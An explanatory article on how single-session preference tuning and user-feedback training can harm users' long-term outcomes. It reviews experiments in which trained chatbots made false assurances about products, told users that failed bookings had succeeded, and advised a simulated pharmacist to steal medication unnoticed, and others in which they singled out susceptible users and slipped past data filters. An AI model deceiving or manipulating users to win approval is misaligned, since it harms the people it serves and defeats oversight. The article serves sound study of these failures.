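# Single-session preference comparisons and users' long-term outcomes

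## What a preference comparison records and what it leaves out

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People, or AI systems standing in for them, compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce more replies like the ones picked. The method did much to turn text-prediction systems into assistants that answer questions clearly and in a friendly tone. People make these judgements within one turn or one session, so they can't take into account how a reply affects the user over the following weeks.

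Some researchers suspect that this gap leaves users worse off. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on momentary approval fails people who turn to chatbots for help with relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, and that providers should offer at least one mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. The suspicion combines the claim that short-term feedback favours some trait, such as flattery, with the claim that this trait harms people over weeks. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need quite different evidence.

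### From a choice between two replies to a tuned model

A student pastes a clumsy paragraph into a chatbot and asks for help. The chatbot produces two replies, a polished rewrite and a set of questions that would lead the student to fix the paragraph herself. In a preference comparison, a rater reads both and picks one, in this case the rewrite. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the rater only has to prefer the chosen reply to the other one, so the chosen reply may still be bad or even incorrect. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer the chosen reply, on a scale of up to eight points, and then reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

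No one can have a person judge every reply during training, so developers fit a reward model: a language model that they alter to put out a single number, r, for each prompt and reply. The usual fit rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the rewrite scores 2 and the questions score 0, the formula gives the rewrite an 88% chance of winning. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

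In the last step, the chatbot generates replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm tunes the chatbot to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. Without a penalty for moving far from the starting model, the chatbot would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers add one. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The underlying mathematics is the same, and the tuned chatbot contains an implicit reward model.

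Reinforcement learning can in principle handle delayed consequences well. A program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart collects a reward for every moment the pole stays up, so if a bad push makes the pole fall, the program loses all the rewards it would have collected later. Preference tuning doesn't use this feature. Lambert notes that each episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and that in the standard set-up the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Developers can extend the episode over several turns of a conversation, but the student's exam in June still falls outside it.

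It is hard to tell from outside the companies how much they still rely on human comparisons. Lambert's textbook (September 2026 edition) describes the balance between human and AI-generated preference labels in the latest models as unknown. A human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent, so AI labels have become standard in published research. Lambert also reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which has two authors at Anthropic, describes human feedback as still central to this stage of training, alongside data that developers generate from written specifications. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which can refer to labels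 from people or from AI judges.

The substitutes for human comparisons do not by themselves measure users' long-term outcomes either. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads a written principle and two replies and picks the reply that fits the principle better. A rubric splits the judgement into a list of criteria for one prompt. Both methods judge the text of the reply at the time it is given. Checkable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and programming, depend on an observed result, such as whether the answer matches or the program passes its tests. But that result concerns only the task, so code that passes every test earns full reward whether or not the person who asked for it is learning to program.

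### Outcomes in the user, traits in the reply

A later outcome is a user's state days, weeks or months after a reply. One such outcome is dependence, a continued or growing need for the chatbot that its benefits do not explain. Someone who cannot choose a dinner without asking a chatbot, and eats no better for asking, is dependent. Heavy use alone is not dependence, since someone may open a chatbot forty times a day because it does half her job. Overreliance means accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement would have been better. It can occur within a single session, and it is a later outcome when it becomes habitual.

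Skill loss is a decline in what a person can do unaided after working with an AI system, or a failure to learn the skill at all. Whether this is a harm depends on the skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. In their framework, a lost skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Likewise, they do not count deference as a problem in itself. An experiment in which people perform worse without their chatbot therefore measures skill loss, but calling that loss a harm requires a further argument that they will need to perform without it.

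A reply is sycophantic if it gives the user agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant. Researchers define this more or less broadly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count agreement with a false belief that the prompt states or implies. Anderson and colleagues also include endorsing a user's framing when the evidence is weak or the proposed action could do harm. The narrower definition is much easier to measure, because someone can look up whether the belief is false. Most advice about partners, quarrels and careers falls under the broader one, where a rater and a researcher may disagree about what the facts warrant.

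### Why later outcomes are missing from the label

The most obvious reason is that raters and users judge a reply before anyone has acted on it, checked its claims or met the consequences, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The study used a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away and again once an email or a visited page suggested a related action, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks. The extension captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second reflection. Ratings of trust shifted between the two occasions (p = 0.045), mostly downward, and participants attributed the changes to what they found when they checked other sources or reconsidered their options. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had eight participants and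 the p-value barely clears the usual threshold on one of six rating scales. The second rating also measures the user's opinion of the reply, not the user's own state.

Hindsight feedback, in which developers wait for the consequences or simulate them before asking for a rating, could address the timing of ratings, but timing is only part of the problem.

Waiting helps much less with outcomes that result from extended use. If a student received a set of questions in place of one polished rewrite, but her other five hundred requests were handled as before, her writing next summer would be the same. Anderson and colleagues list regret, entrenched beliefs, reduced confidence in one's own abilities and gradual overreliance among the harms that build up through repeated small nudges. They also cite press accounts in which families describe weeks of growing reliance, social withdrawal and lost sleep,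 and rarely a single catastrophic reply. These accounts cannot establish how often this happens or what caused it, but they illustrate the problem known in reinforcement learning as credit assignment. The longer the delay, the harder it is to tell which of many actions produced a result.

Suppose, for illustration, that one ready-made rewrite lowers a student's later writing score by a thousandth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ. By a common rule of thumb for sizing trials, a trial would need about 16 million students in each of two groups to detect that effect. If 500 such replies add up to half a standard deviation, a trial that gives each group a different chatbot for the whole period needs about 64 students per group. Outcomes of this kind should therefore be studied by comparing one chatbot with another over months. A preference label compares only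 two replies, so it can't make that comparison even if the rater fills it in much later.

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data behind the most popular models, and it is still an open question how well their judgements carry over to users. The worker who prefers the rewrite has no essay due and will not sit the exam. Developers also pool the workers' choices. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a reward model as built from the aggregate comparisons of many crowdworkers and used to score any piece of text. A reply that suits most people but does some harm to a lonely or easily discouraged person therefore gets the same score for both, unless the prompt reveals that person's vulnerability.

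User reactions in a live product, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, come from the person who will live with the result. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company uses these signals in shaping ChatGPT's behaviour. But someone who wrote an essay has a stake in hearing that it is good, unlike a paid rater. The newsletter Interconnects argues that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the replies. A developer who switches from paid raters to users may therefore get ratings that better reflect users' circumstances but are more easily swayed by flattery. Neither group knows, when rating a reply, how it will affect the user later.

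Developers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that raters can foresee some consequences, and that employers can tell them to weigh these. Raters don't need a follow-up study to see that a reply with a dangerous drug dose will hurt someone, or that a finished homework sheet teaches little. Buyers of preference data already agree with their suppliers on long instructions covering priorities and corner cases, which could easily include a line about the user's future. The same line could go into a written principle or a rubric for an AI judge. OpenAI has said it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether a user liked the answer in the moment.

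Instructions like these let raters' forecasts of later outcomes influence the label. A forecast about the drug dose is nearly as good as an observation, but a forecast about the effect of six months of warm, agreeable conversation is close to guesswork, because a rater who never learns what happened to the user cannot find out that her guesses are wrong. Lambert also questions whether professional raters follow the preferences in their instructions or fall back on their own. Outsiders cannot check this for commercial models because the companies do not publish the data.

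### What tuning does to an outcome that the reward ignores

An outcome left out of the reward may or may not get worse, depending on how it varies across the replies the chatbot might give. The standard model of preference tuning gives the exact relationship.

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, which gives each possible reply y to some prompt a probability $\pi_0(y)$. Tuning looks for a new model $\pi$ that earns a high average reward without straying too far:

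$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\;-\;\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\eta$ sets how hard the tuning pushes. The problem has a known solution:

$$\pi_\eta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z(\eta)},\qquad Z(\eta)=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}$$

Each reply's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z rescales the new probabilities so that they sum to one. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

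Now let L(y) be what a reply contributes to some later outcome, with higher values better for the user, and suppose that r takes no account of it. The average of L under the tuned model is

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[L]=\frac{1}{Z(\eta)}\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}L(y)$$

Differentiating with respect to $\eta$ by the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[L]=\mathbb{E}_\eta[rL]-\mathbb{E}_\eta[r]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[L]=\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(r,L)$$

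As tuning gets stronger, the average later outcome changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, taken over the replies that the model currently gives. If replies with higher reward tend to lead to worse later outcomes, the covariance is negative and any further tuning lowers the average. Shapira and colleagues prove that the total change from the starting model in a quantity's average equals the covariance under $\pi_0$ between that quantity and $e^{\eta r}$, divided by Z. They apply this result to sycophancy, but the algebra holds for any bounded quantity that depends only on the prompt and the reply, so it can also be applied to a later outcome.

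Suppose the starting model gives three different replies to the student's request, each equally often. The values for each reply's appeal and later effect are invented.

| Reply | r | L | Share before tuning | Share at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished rewrite | 2 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Rewrite with explanation | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Questions only | 0 | +1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The weights at η = 1 are $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$, or 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column. Average reward rises from 1 to about 1.58, so the tuning has worked by the developer's measure. Average L falls from 0 to about −0.58. It reaches −0.85 at η = 2, and stronger tuning moves it towards −1, where the chatbot writes the paragraph every time.

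If we reverse the signs of L, so that the appealing reply also serves the student later, the same tuning pressure raises the average to +0.58. Clear and correct explanations plausibly belong here, which is one reason preference tuning can benefit people over months even when no one has measured those longer-term outcomes. Tuning does not change the average of an outcome that is independent of r. For example, if we split each row of the table into two equally likely versions of the reply, one with L = +1 and one with L = −1, tuning changes the probabilities of both by the same factor, so the average remains 0 however strong the tuning is.

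The example also shows how much raters' foresight matters. If raters count each unit of L as half a unit of appeal, the rewards become 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and at η = 1 average L falls to −0.32 instead of −0.58. If they count it as a full unit, the three replies tie and tuning changes nothing. If they count it as two units, the order reverses and the student gains. Partial foresight therefore reduces the harm without removing it, and the break-even weight depends on how much immediate appeal drops for each unit of L gained.

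The covariance in the formula is across different replies to the same prompt. A survey showing that people who like their chatbot most are also the loneliest does not estimate it, because the survey compares different people with different prompts. For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues show that the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the trait's frequency in the starting model, so tuning hardly changes a trait that the model almost never or almost always shows. The direction of the shift can also change with the strength of tuning if a few replies with the trait earn extremely high rewards.

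A more serious limit is that L(y) assigns a contribution to each single reply, while some outcomes build up over many replies. If the contributions add, a tiny negative covariance becomes a large loss over thousands of replies. But effects on habits may not add this way, because a student who gets used to rewrites will start sending different requests, and the formula treats the requests as fixed.

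### The chain of evidence

For preference tuning to harm users in the long run by way of some trait, five things have to hold:

1. People favour the trait when they judge replies within a session.
2. Reward models learn to score the trait highly.
3. Tuning against those reward models makes the trait more common in the chatbot.
4. The trait worsens a later outcome.
5. Users of the tuned chatbot end up worse off than users of a differently tuned one.

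The first three links concern raters and models, and researchers can test them in days on a computer. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy from a bias among raters, through the reward a model learns from them, to the tuned model's behaviour. In their experiments, rewards were often higher for agreement than for correction, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. These results don't bear on link 4. Testing it requires following people for weeks or months, ideally after randomly assigning them a chatbot with or without the trait.

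People tend to judge the whole chain of claims in these arguments by the link with the best evidence. But if each of five links has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole chain has only about a one in three chance. The links also have to concern the same trait, so proof that raters like flattery can't be combined with proof that long-winded answers waste people's time.

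Link 5 requires more than link 4 because tuning changes many traits at once. A chatbot may become more flattering but also clearer, more patient and less prone to refuse harmless requests, and all of these changes affect its users together. The comparison is with another chatbot that someone could build and people would use, so a trial against no chatbot doesn't test this link. Some people given a franker model will ask it fewer questions, and some will leave for a competitor that flatters them. Both affect how that model's users end up, even if a trial of the trait among people who keep using the model doesn't measure those responses.

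## Training experiments with immediate and delayed feedback

Researchers can isolate the effect of feedback timing by training the same chatbot twice and changing only when the rater judges it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. One copy learned from a simulated customer's judgements at the end of the chat, and the other from her judgements after she found out what she had bought. The second method is hindsight feedback with simulated consequences.

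### A shopping chatbot judged before and after the purchase

A customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, and the shop offers three sets. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each set, although some entries may be unspecified. The customer can't see the features, so she has to ask it about them. After the chat she buys one set or none.

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from Meta, gave the advice, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B acted as the customer and simulated the outcome. For each training label, the simulated customer chatted with two shops and picked the one with the more satisfactory service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and tested the chatbots on 1,200 other scenarios.

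Under immediate feedback, the customer picked a shop straight after the chats. Under partial hindsight, she first learned something about the outcome, such as whether her new television had 8K. Under oracle hindsight, she received all the outcome information before choosing.

The researchers scored each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the shop's lowest price for such an item divided by the price the customer paid. If the two 8K sets cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one scores 0.77. The table gives average results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that tunes the chatbot against a reward model, and DPO (direct preference optimization) tunes it without a separate reward model.

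| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the PPO chatbot trained with immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71, so they would have done better to leave without buying anything. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of them bought something that lacked the feature they had asked for. Partial hindsight raised average utility to 0.18, still far below the 1 that a fully informed customer could usually reach. With oracle hindsight, satisfaction and utility aligned. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in experiments with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

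This is the negative covariance described in the previous section. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same trained models, varied the information given to Llama-3-8B about the cheapest item. When the model's table showed that the item lacked the feature, the model claimed that the item had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and in 67.9% afterwards. When the table left the feature unspecified, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates suggested that the model had mostly stopped reporting its beliefs rather than become confused about the facts.

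### Why immediate feedback rewards raised expectations

A simplified version of the shop, ignoring prices, makes the incentive visible. Let p be the real probability that a television has 8K, and let q be the probability that the customer assigns to this after the chat. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving empty-handed 0. Before the box arrives, she values the purchase at

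$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot(-1)=2q-1$$

while its real expected value is 2p − 1. She buys if q is above one half.

The chatbot's reply can change q but not p. Suppose that no television in the shop has 8K, so p = 0. An honest chatbot tells the customer this, and she leaves with a value of 0. A dishonest chatbot assures her that one set has 8K, which raises q to 0.9. She now expects a value of 0.8, buys the set and ends up with −1. If she compares the two shops before delivery, she compares 0.8 with 0. With these values as scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the dishonest shop a 69% chance of being preferred. Training then makes false assurances more common, because the label is recorded before the customer finds out that the set lacks 8K.

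If she compares the shops after delivery, the dishonest shop scores −1 and the other scores 0, so the chance that she prefers the dishonest shop falls to 27%. Persuading her to buy now then raises the chatbot's expected score only when p is above one half, which is when the television is likely to suit her and she should buy it.

Training on simulated outcomes works only if those outcomes don't depend on what the chatbot claimed. Liang and colleagues point out that a developer can ensure this by leaving the chat out of the simulator's prompt. A crude simulator will still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't get a higher reward by causing them. When the researchers used the small Llama-2-7B itself to simulate outcomes, PPO training still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the much larger simulator.

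The theory also treats the customer's preferences as fixed, which is reasonable for a television. But a person who has come to rely on a chatbot over six months may rate that reliance highly in hindsight because the chatbot has changed what she wants or how well she thinks she could cope alone. Hindsight would then give her more information but would not correct the standard she judges by.

### People shopping with the two chatbots

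Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person worked through one of ten shopping scenarios and was randomly assigned answers from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both tuned with DPO. The participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement the researchers had set. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

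| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback led real people to worse decisions, and they recognized this once they knew the outcome. This is good evidence that such training harms real people as well as simulated customers, although nobody spent their own money and the median session lasted under five minutes.

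The ratings given before the outcome support the argument less strongly. The two chatbots scored almost the same, whereas the misleading one should have scored clearly higher if people favoured false assurances. Participants seem to have been unable to tell the chatbots apart. Among users of the misleading one, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47). Training on ratings like these would do little to favour either honesty or deception.

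A separate check gives more support for using simulated customers. For each of ten training scenarios, 30 people said which of two shops they preferred, and the majority agreed with the language model in all ten. But ten matches out of ten would occur about 5% of the time if the true rate of agreement were only 74%. The check also doesn't isolate false claims from other things that might make one shop's service better.

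### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In late 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied a chatbot that learns directly from its users' approval. They built four settings:

- A therapy chatbot talks to people with problems such as drinking, gambling or theft. Susceptible users want encouragement and give high ratings when they get it.
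- A booking assistant tries to reserve flights, hotels, restaurants or events, but its booking tool always fails. The user can't see the error.
- An advice chatbot hears from people who are considering a harmful act for the first time, such as taking up smoking.
- A general chatbot answers political questions from users who like to hear their own views.

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round of training, the chatbot held 160 conversations, each from a different starting situation, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the ten highest-rated conversations as good and the ten lowest-rated as bad, as a stand-in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples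 without needing pairs of replies to the same prompt. The updated chatbot held the next 160 conversations, and this repeated until ratings levelled off.

Before training, the model behaved well apart from some replies in the advice setting. Within a few rounds it was giving harmful replies in all four settings, and these became more extreme as training went on. A simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit asked whether she could sell medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The therapy chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

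This result was partly built in, because the researchers told the simulated users to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. In the advice setting, for example, users who take the harmful step have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards. The informative finding is that the model's earlier safety training did little to prevent the result. Chance variation between conversations was enough for KTO to produce harmful replies without directing the model towards them.

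### Picking out susceptible users

Most people who tell a therapist about their drinking don't want to be encouraged to drink more, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users rewarded sensible advice, and a minority rewarded encouragement. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the other users as independent.

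Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The way training examples were selected helps to explain why such a small group had so much influence. Two per cent of 160 conversations is about three, and if all three received top ratings, they would make up almost a third of the ten good examples in that round.

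The model could learn to treat users differently even when their profile didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, the groups differed only in whether their favourite colour was red or blue, and the model learned to encourage only those who liked red. In another, the opening information was identical, so the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

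A live chatbot that stores personal details and trains on each user's reactions could likewise learn to behave differently with different people, including in ways that are bad for them. An average over all users could hide this, since 98% of the simulated users received good advice.

### Safeguards that helped and failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This made little difference to harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

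They then asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each update. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that reservations had succeeded. But the assistant began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter did not remove these conversations.

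In the therapy and political settings, filtering the training data failed for a different reason. The judge recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from borderline examples that the judge failed to flag, and it went on to produce plainly harmful replies. Such a judge could still be useful for blocking replies before they reach users, because it recognised many of the bad ones.

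Standard tests also missed much of the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but the harmful advice remained, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

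### A wider range of models

The 2024 experiment used a few small models and one main training method. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens adapted three settings from that experiment and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. They trained the models with GRPO, generating five replies to each prompt and comparing the replies' ratings. This is closer to a preference comparison than the earlier method, which ranked conversations with different users and could therefore reward a reply because its user was easy to please.

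The researchers measured how much more harmful replies to susceptible users became than replies to others. This gap was much smaller for larger models in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but it increased with model size in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

Part of the difference came from how the models could identify susceptible users. The therapy prompt cast the chatbot as a therapist and openly described the user's vulnerability, and larger models responded more cautiously. In the advice setting, the only clue was the user's approval-seeking writing style, which larger models were better at detecting and exploiting. When Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice chatbot a therapist, stated the user's vulnerability and removed the approval-seeking style, the pattern became similar to the one in the therapy setting.

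Safety training affected how harmful the models became more than size alone did. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. This qualifies the 2024 finding that safety training gave little protection. GRPO can reinforce only replies that a model already produces fairly often for a given prompt, whereas selecting the best ten of 160 conversations can reinforce a rare harmful reply.

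In both the therapy and advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to earn more approval, while cautionary phrases, refusals and suggestions to see a professional earned less. A chatbot could therefore please users without endorsing their plans, but the ratings also discouraged it from referring them to professionals. The ratings came from a simulated rater, and a second language model agreed poorly with them.

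### From simulated approval to months of use

The evidence is least direct for the first link in the chain, that people favour the trait within a session. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models using the choices of simulated audiences between pairs of sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harmful content, but the levels were often low, and disinformation fell in the other two combinations. For one model's sales pitches, the researchers also asked real people which text would make them more likely to buy, and people chose the trained version 56.2% of the time. But the share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so false claims can't account for most of the preference.

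The next two links have stronger evidence, at least for small models and simulated raters. In the PPO version of the shopping experiment, tuning the chatbot against a reward model trained on the customer's comparisons made the chatbot much worse for customers. The 2024 study supports only the link from reward to behaviour, because it used the simulated users' ratings directly instead of training a separate reward model. In live products, training on user reactions has had milder side effects, such as the overuse of "bye, sending love!" described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Developers of another product concluded in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) that models of user reactions were unsuitable for direct optimisation.

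The shopping study has the more useful design for studying harm to users because it randomly assigned real people to two differently tuned chatbots and measured what happened to them, as a test of the fifth link should. But the outcome was a single pretend purchase, and participants could not switch to another chatbot. The therapy experiments did not measure any later outcome. A language model judged the advice from its text, so harm to the user is inferred, although that inference is safe when the advice is to steal medication.

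Nor does a method that works for purchases automatically extend to slower outcomes. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches an ideal judgement as the rater sees further ahead, provided that later effects count for steadily less. If each step is a day, the weight γ on each new day is 0.99 times the weight on the day before, and the rater sees outcomes up to day N, the unseen share of the total weight is

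$$\gamma^{N+1}=0.99^{31}\approx 0.73\quad\text{for } N=30$$

Even if the rater saw a month of outcomes, 73% of the weight would thus still fall on days they hadn't seen. This hardly matters in the shop, because a buyer can learn a television's resolution as soon as they open the box. It could matter a great deal for a habit that forms over a year, regardless of whether developers simulate the outcome or collect delayed ratings from real users.

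Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour rose no more than it had with one or two steps. None of these experiments included a user returning the next day.

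## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions: Chai, Meta AI and ChatGPT

Companies that run chatbots can see whether a user comes back the next day or the next month. Three have described how they used this behaviour, or quicker reactions such as hearts and thumbs, to decide what their chatbots should write. Chai Research did so in 2023 for a companion app, and Meta and OpenAI followed in 2025 with general assistants. All three compared different versions on different groups of users, but they measured how people used the chatbot and not their well-being.

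### Chai and the longer conversation

People use Chai to chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how they made these characters more engaging without paying anyone to compare replies. They took their labels from three things that users already did:

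- Users carried on chatting or stopped. The last reply or two before a conversation ended counted as failures, and all earlier replies as successes.
- Users could press a button to get a different reply. Each press marked the rejected reply as a failure.
- Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

Such labels are noisy. If a user stops chatting for an unrelated reason, such as dinner being ready, the last replies are labeled as failures even if they were good. The researchers compensated by training on as many as 24 million examples. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

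The reward model was a modified GPT-2, a small and by then old language model. It estimated the probability that a possible reply would count as a success, given the recent conversation. The chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on novels, wrote four possible replies, and the app showed the user only the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the chatbot itself, but users experience much the same thing as with preference tuning. With four replies to choose from, the user sees one that scores in the top quarter of the chatbot's replies 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68% of the time, compared with 25% without selection.

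With 12 million training examples, a reward model that predicted whether users would carry on chatting made conversations 51% longer, and one that predicted retries made them 21% longer. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 70%, but the experiments described in detail reach only about 54%, and part of that comes from switching to a different chatbot. The paper also still contains placeholders such as "X%", so its exact figures may be unreliable.

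Irvine and colleagues then followed new users for 30 days. One group used the chatbot without a reward model, and three groups used it with reward models that predicted different things. Retention here is the share of users who chatted on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
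| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that number to about 130.

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. The version that aimed to avoid retries barely lengthened conversations, but its retention gain was about twice as large. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The retry rate fell by nearly the same amount in all three groups, so it doesn't explain the difference either. A company that chose its reward model by within-session results would have chosen the wrong one even for commercial purposes.

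The retention figures fit two explanations and cannot distinguish between them. The one more favourable to Chai is that users return because the chatbot is a better product. People probably press retry when a reply is dull, confused or out of character, and the chatbot has learned to avoid such replies. The other is that users return because they have become attached to the character, which may happen more easily when it never slips out of its role.

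This was close to the trial needed for the fifth link in the chain, since it compared replies selected in different ways among thousands of people for a month. The researchers could have asked everyone, including those who had left, about mood or loneliness on day 30. They describe measuring conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention. These measures were enough for their purposes, because they regarded engagement and entertainment as the critical property of a social chatbot.

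### Meta AI and the heart button

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which they do on about 0.1% of its messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how a team at Meta trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as one of three rewards.

The team chose hearts because of their link with retention. It compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active between days 8 and 14. After adjusting for first-day usage, a heart ratio 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of being active in that second week. The same increase for thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a higher share of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 8% higher odds would raise a 30% chance of returning to about 31.6%.

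This comparison is between people, not between replies. Someone who likes the chatbot on the first day may both leave hearts and come back, but getting her to leave one more heart wouldn't necessarily make her more likely to return. Like the survey of lonely users in the first section, the figure doesn't estimate the covariance that determines the effect of tuning.

To build the reward model, the team took a million examples from real conversations and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because training on very few hearts would teach the model little about predicting them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate at which users left hearts. The team then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight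 on predicted hearts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 per million prompts | baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

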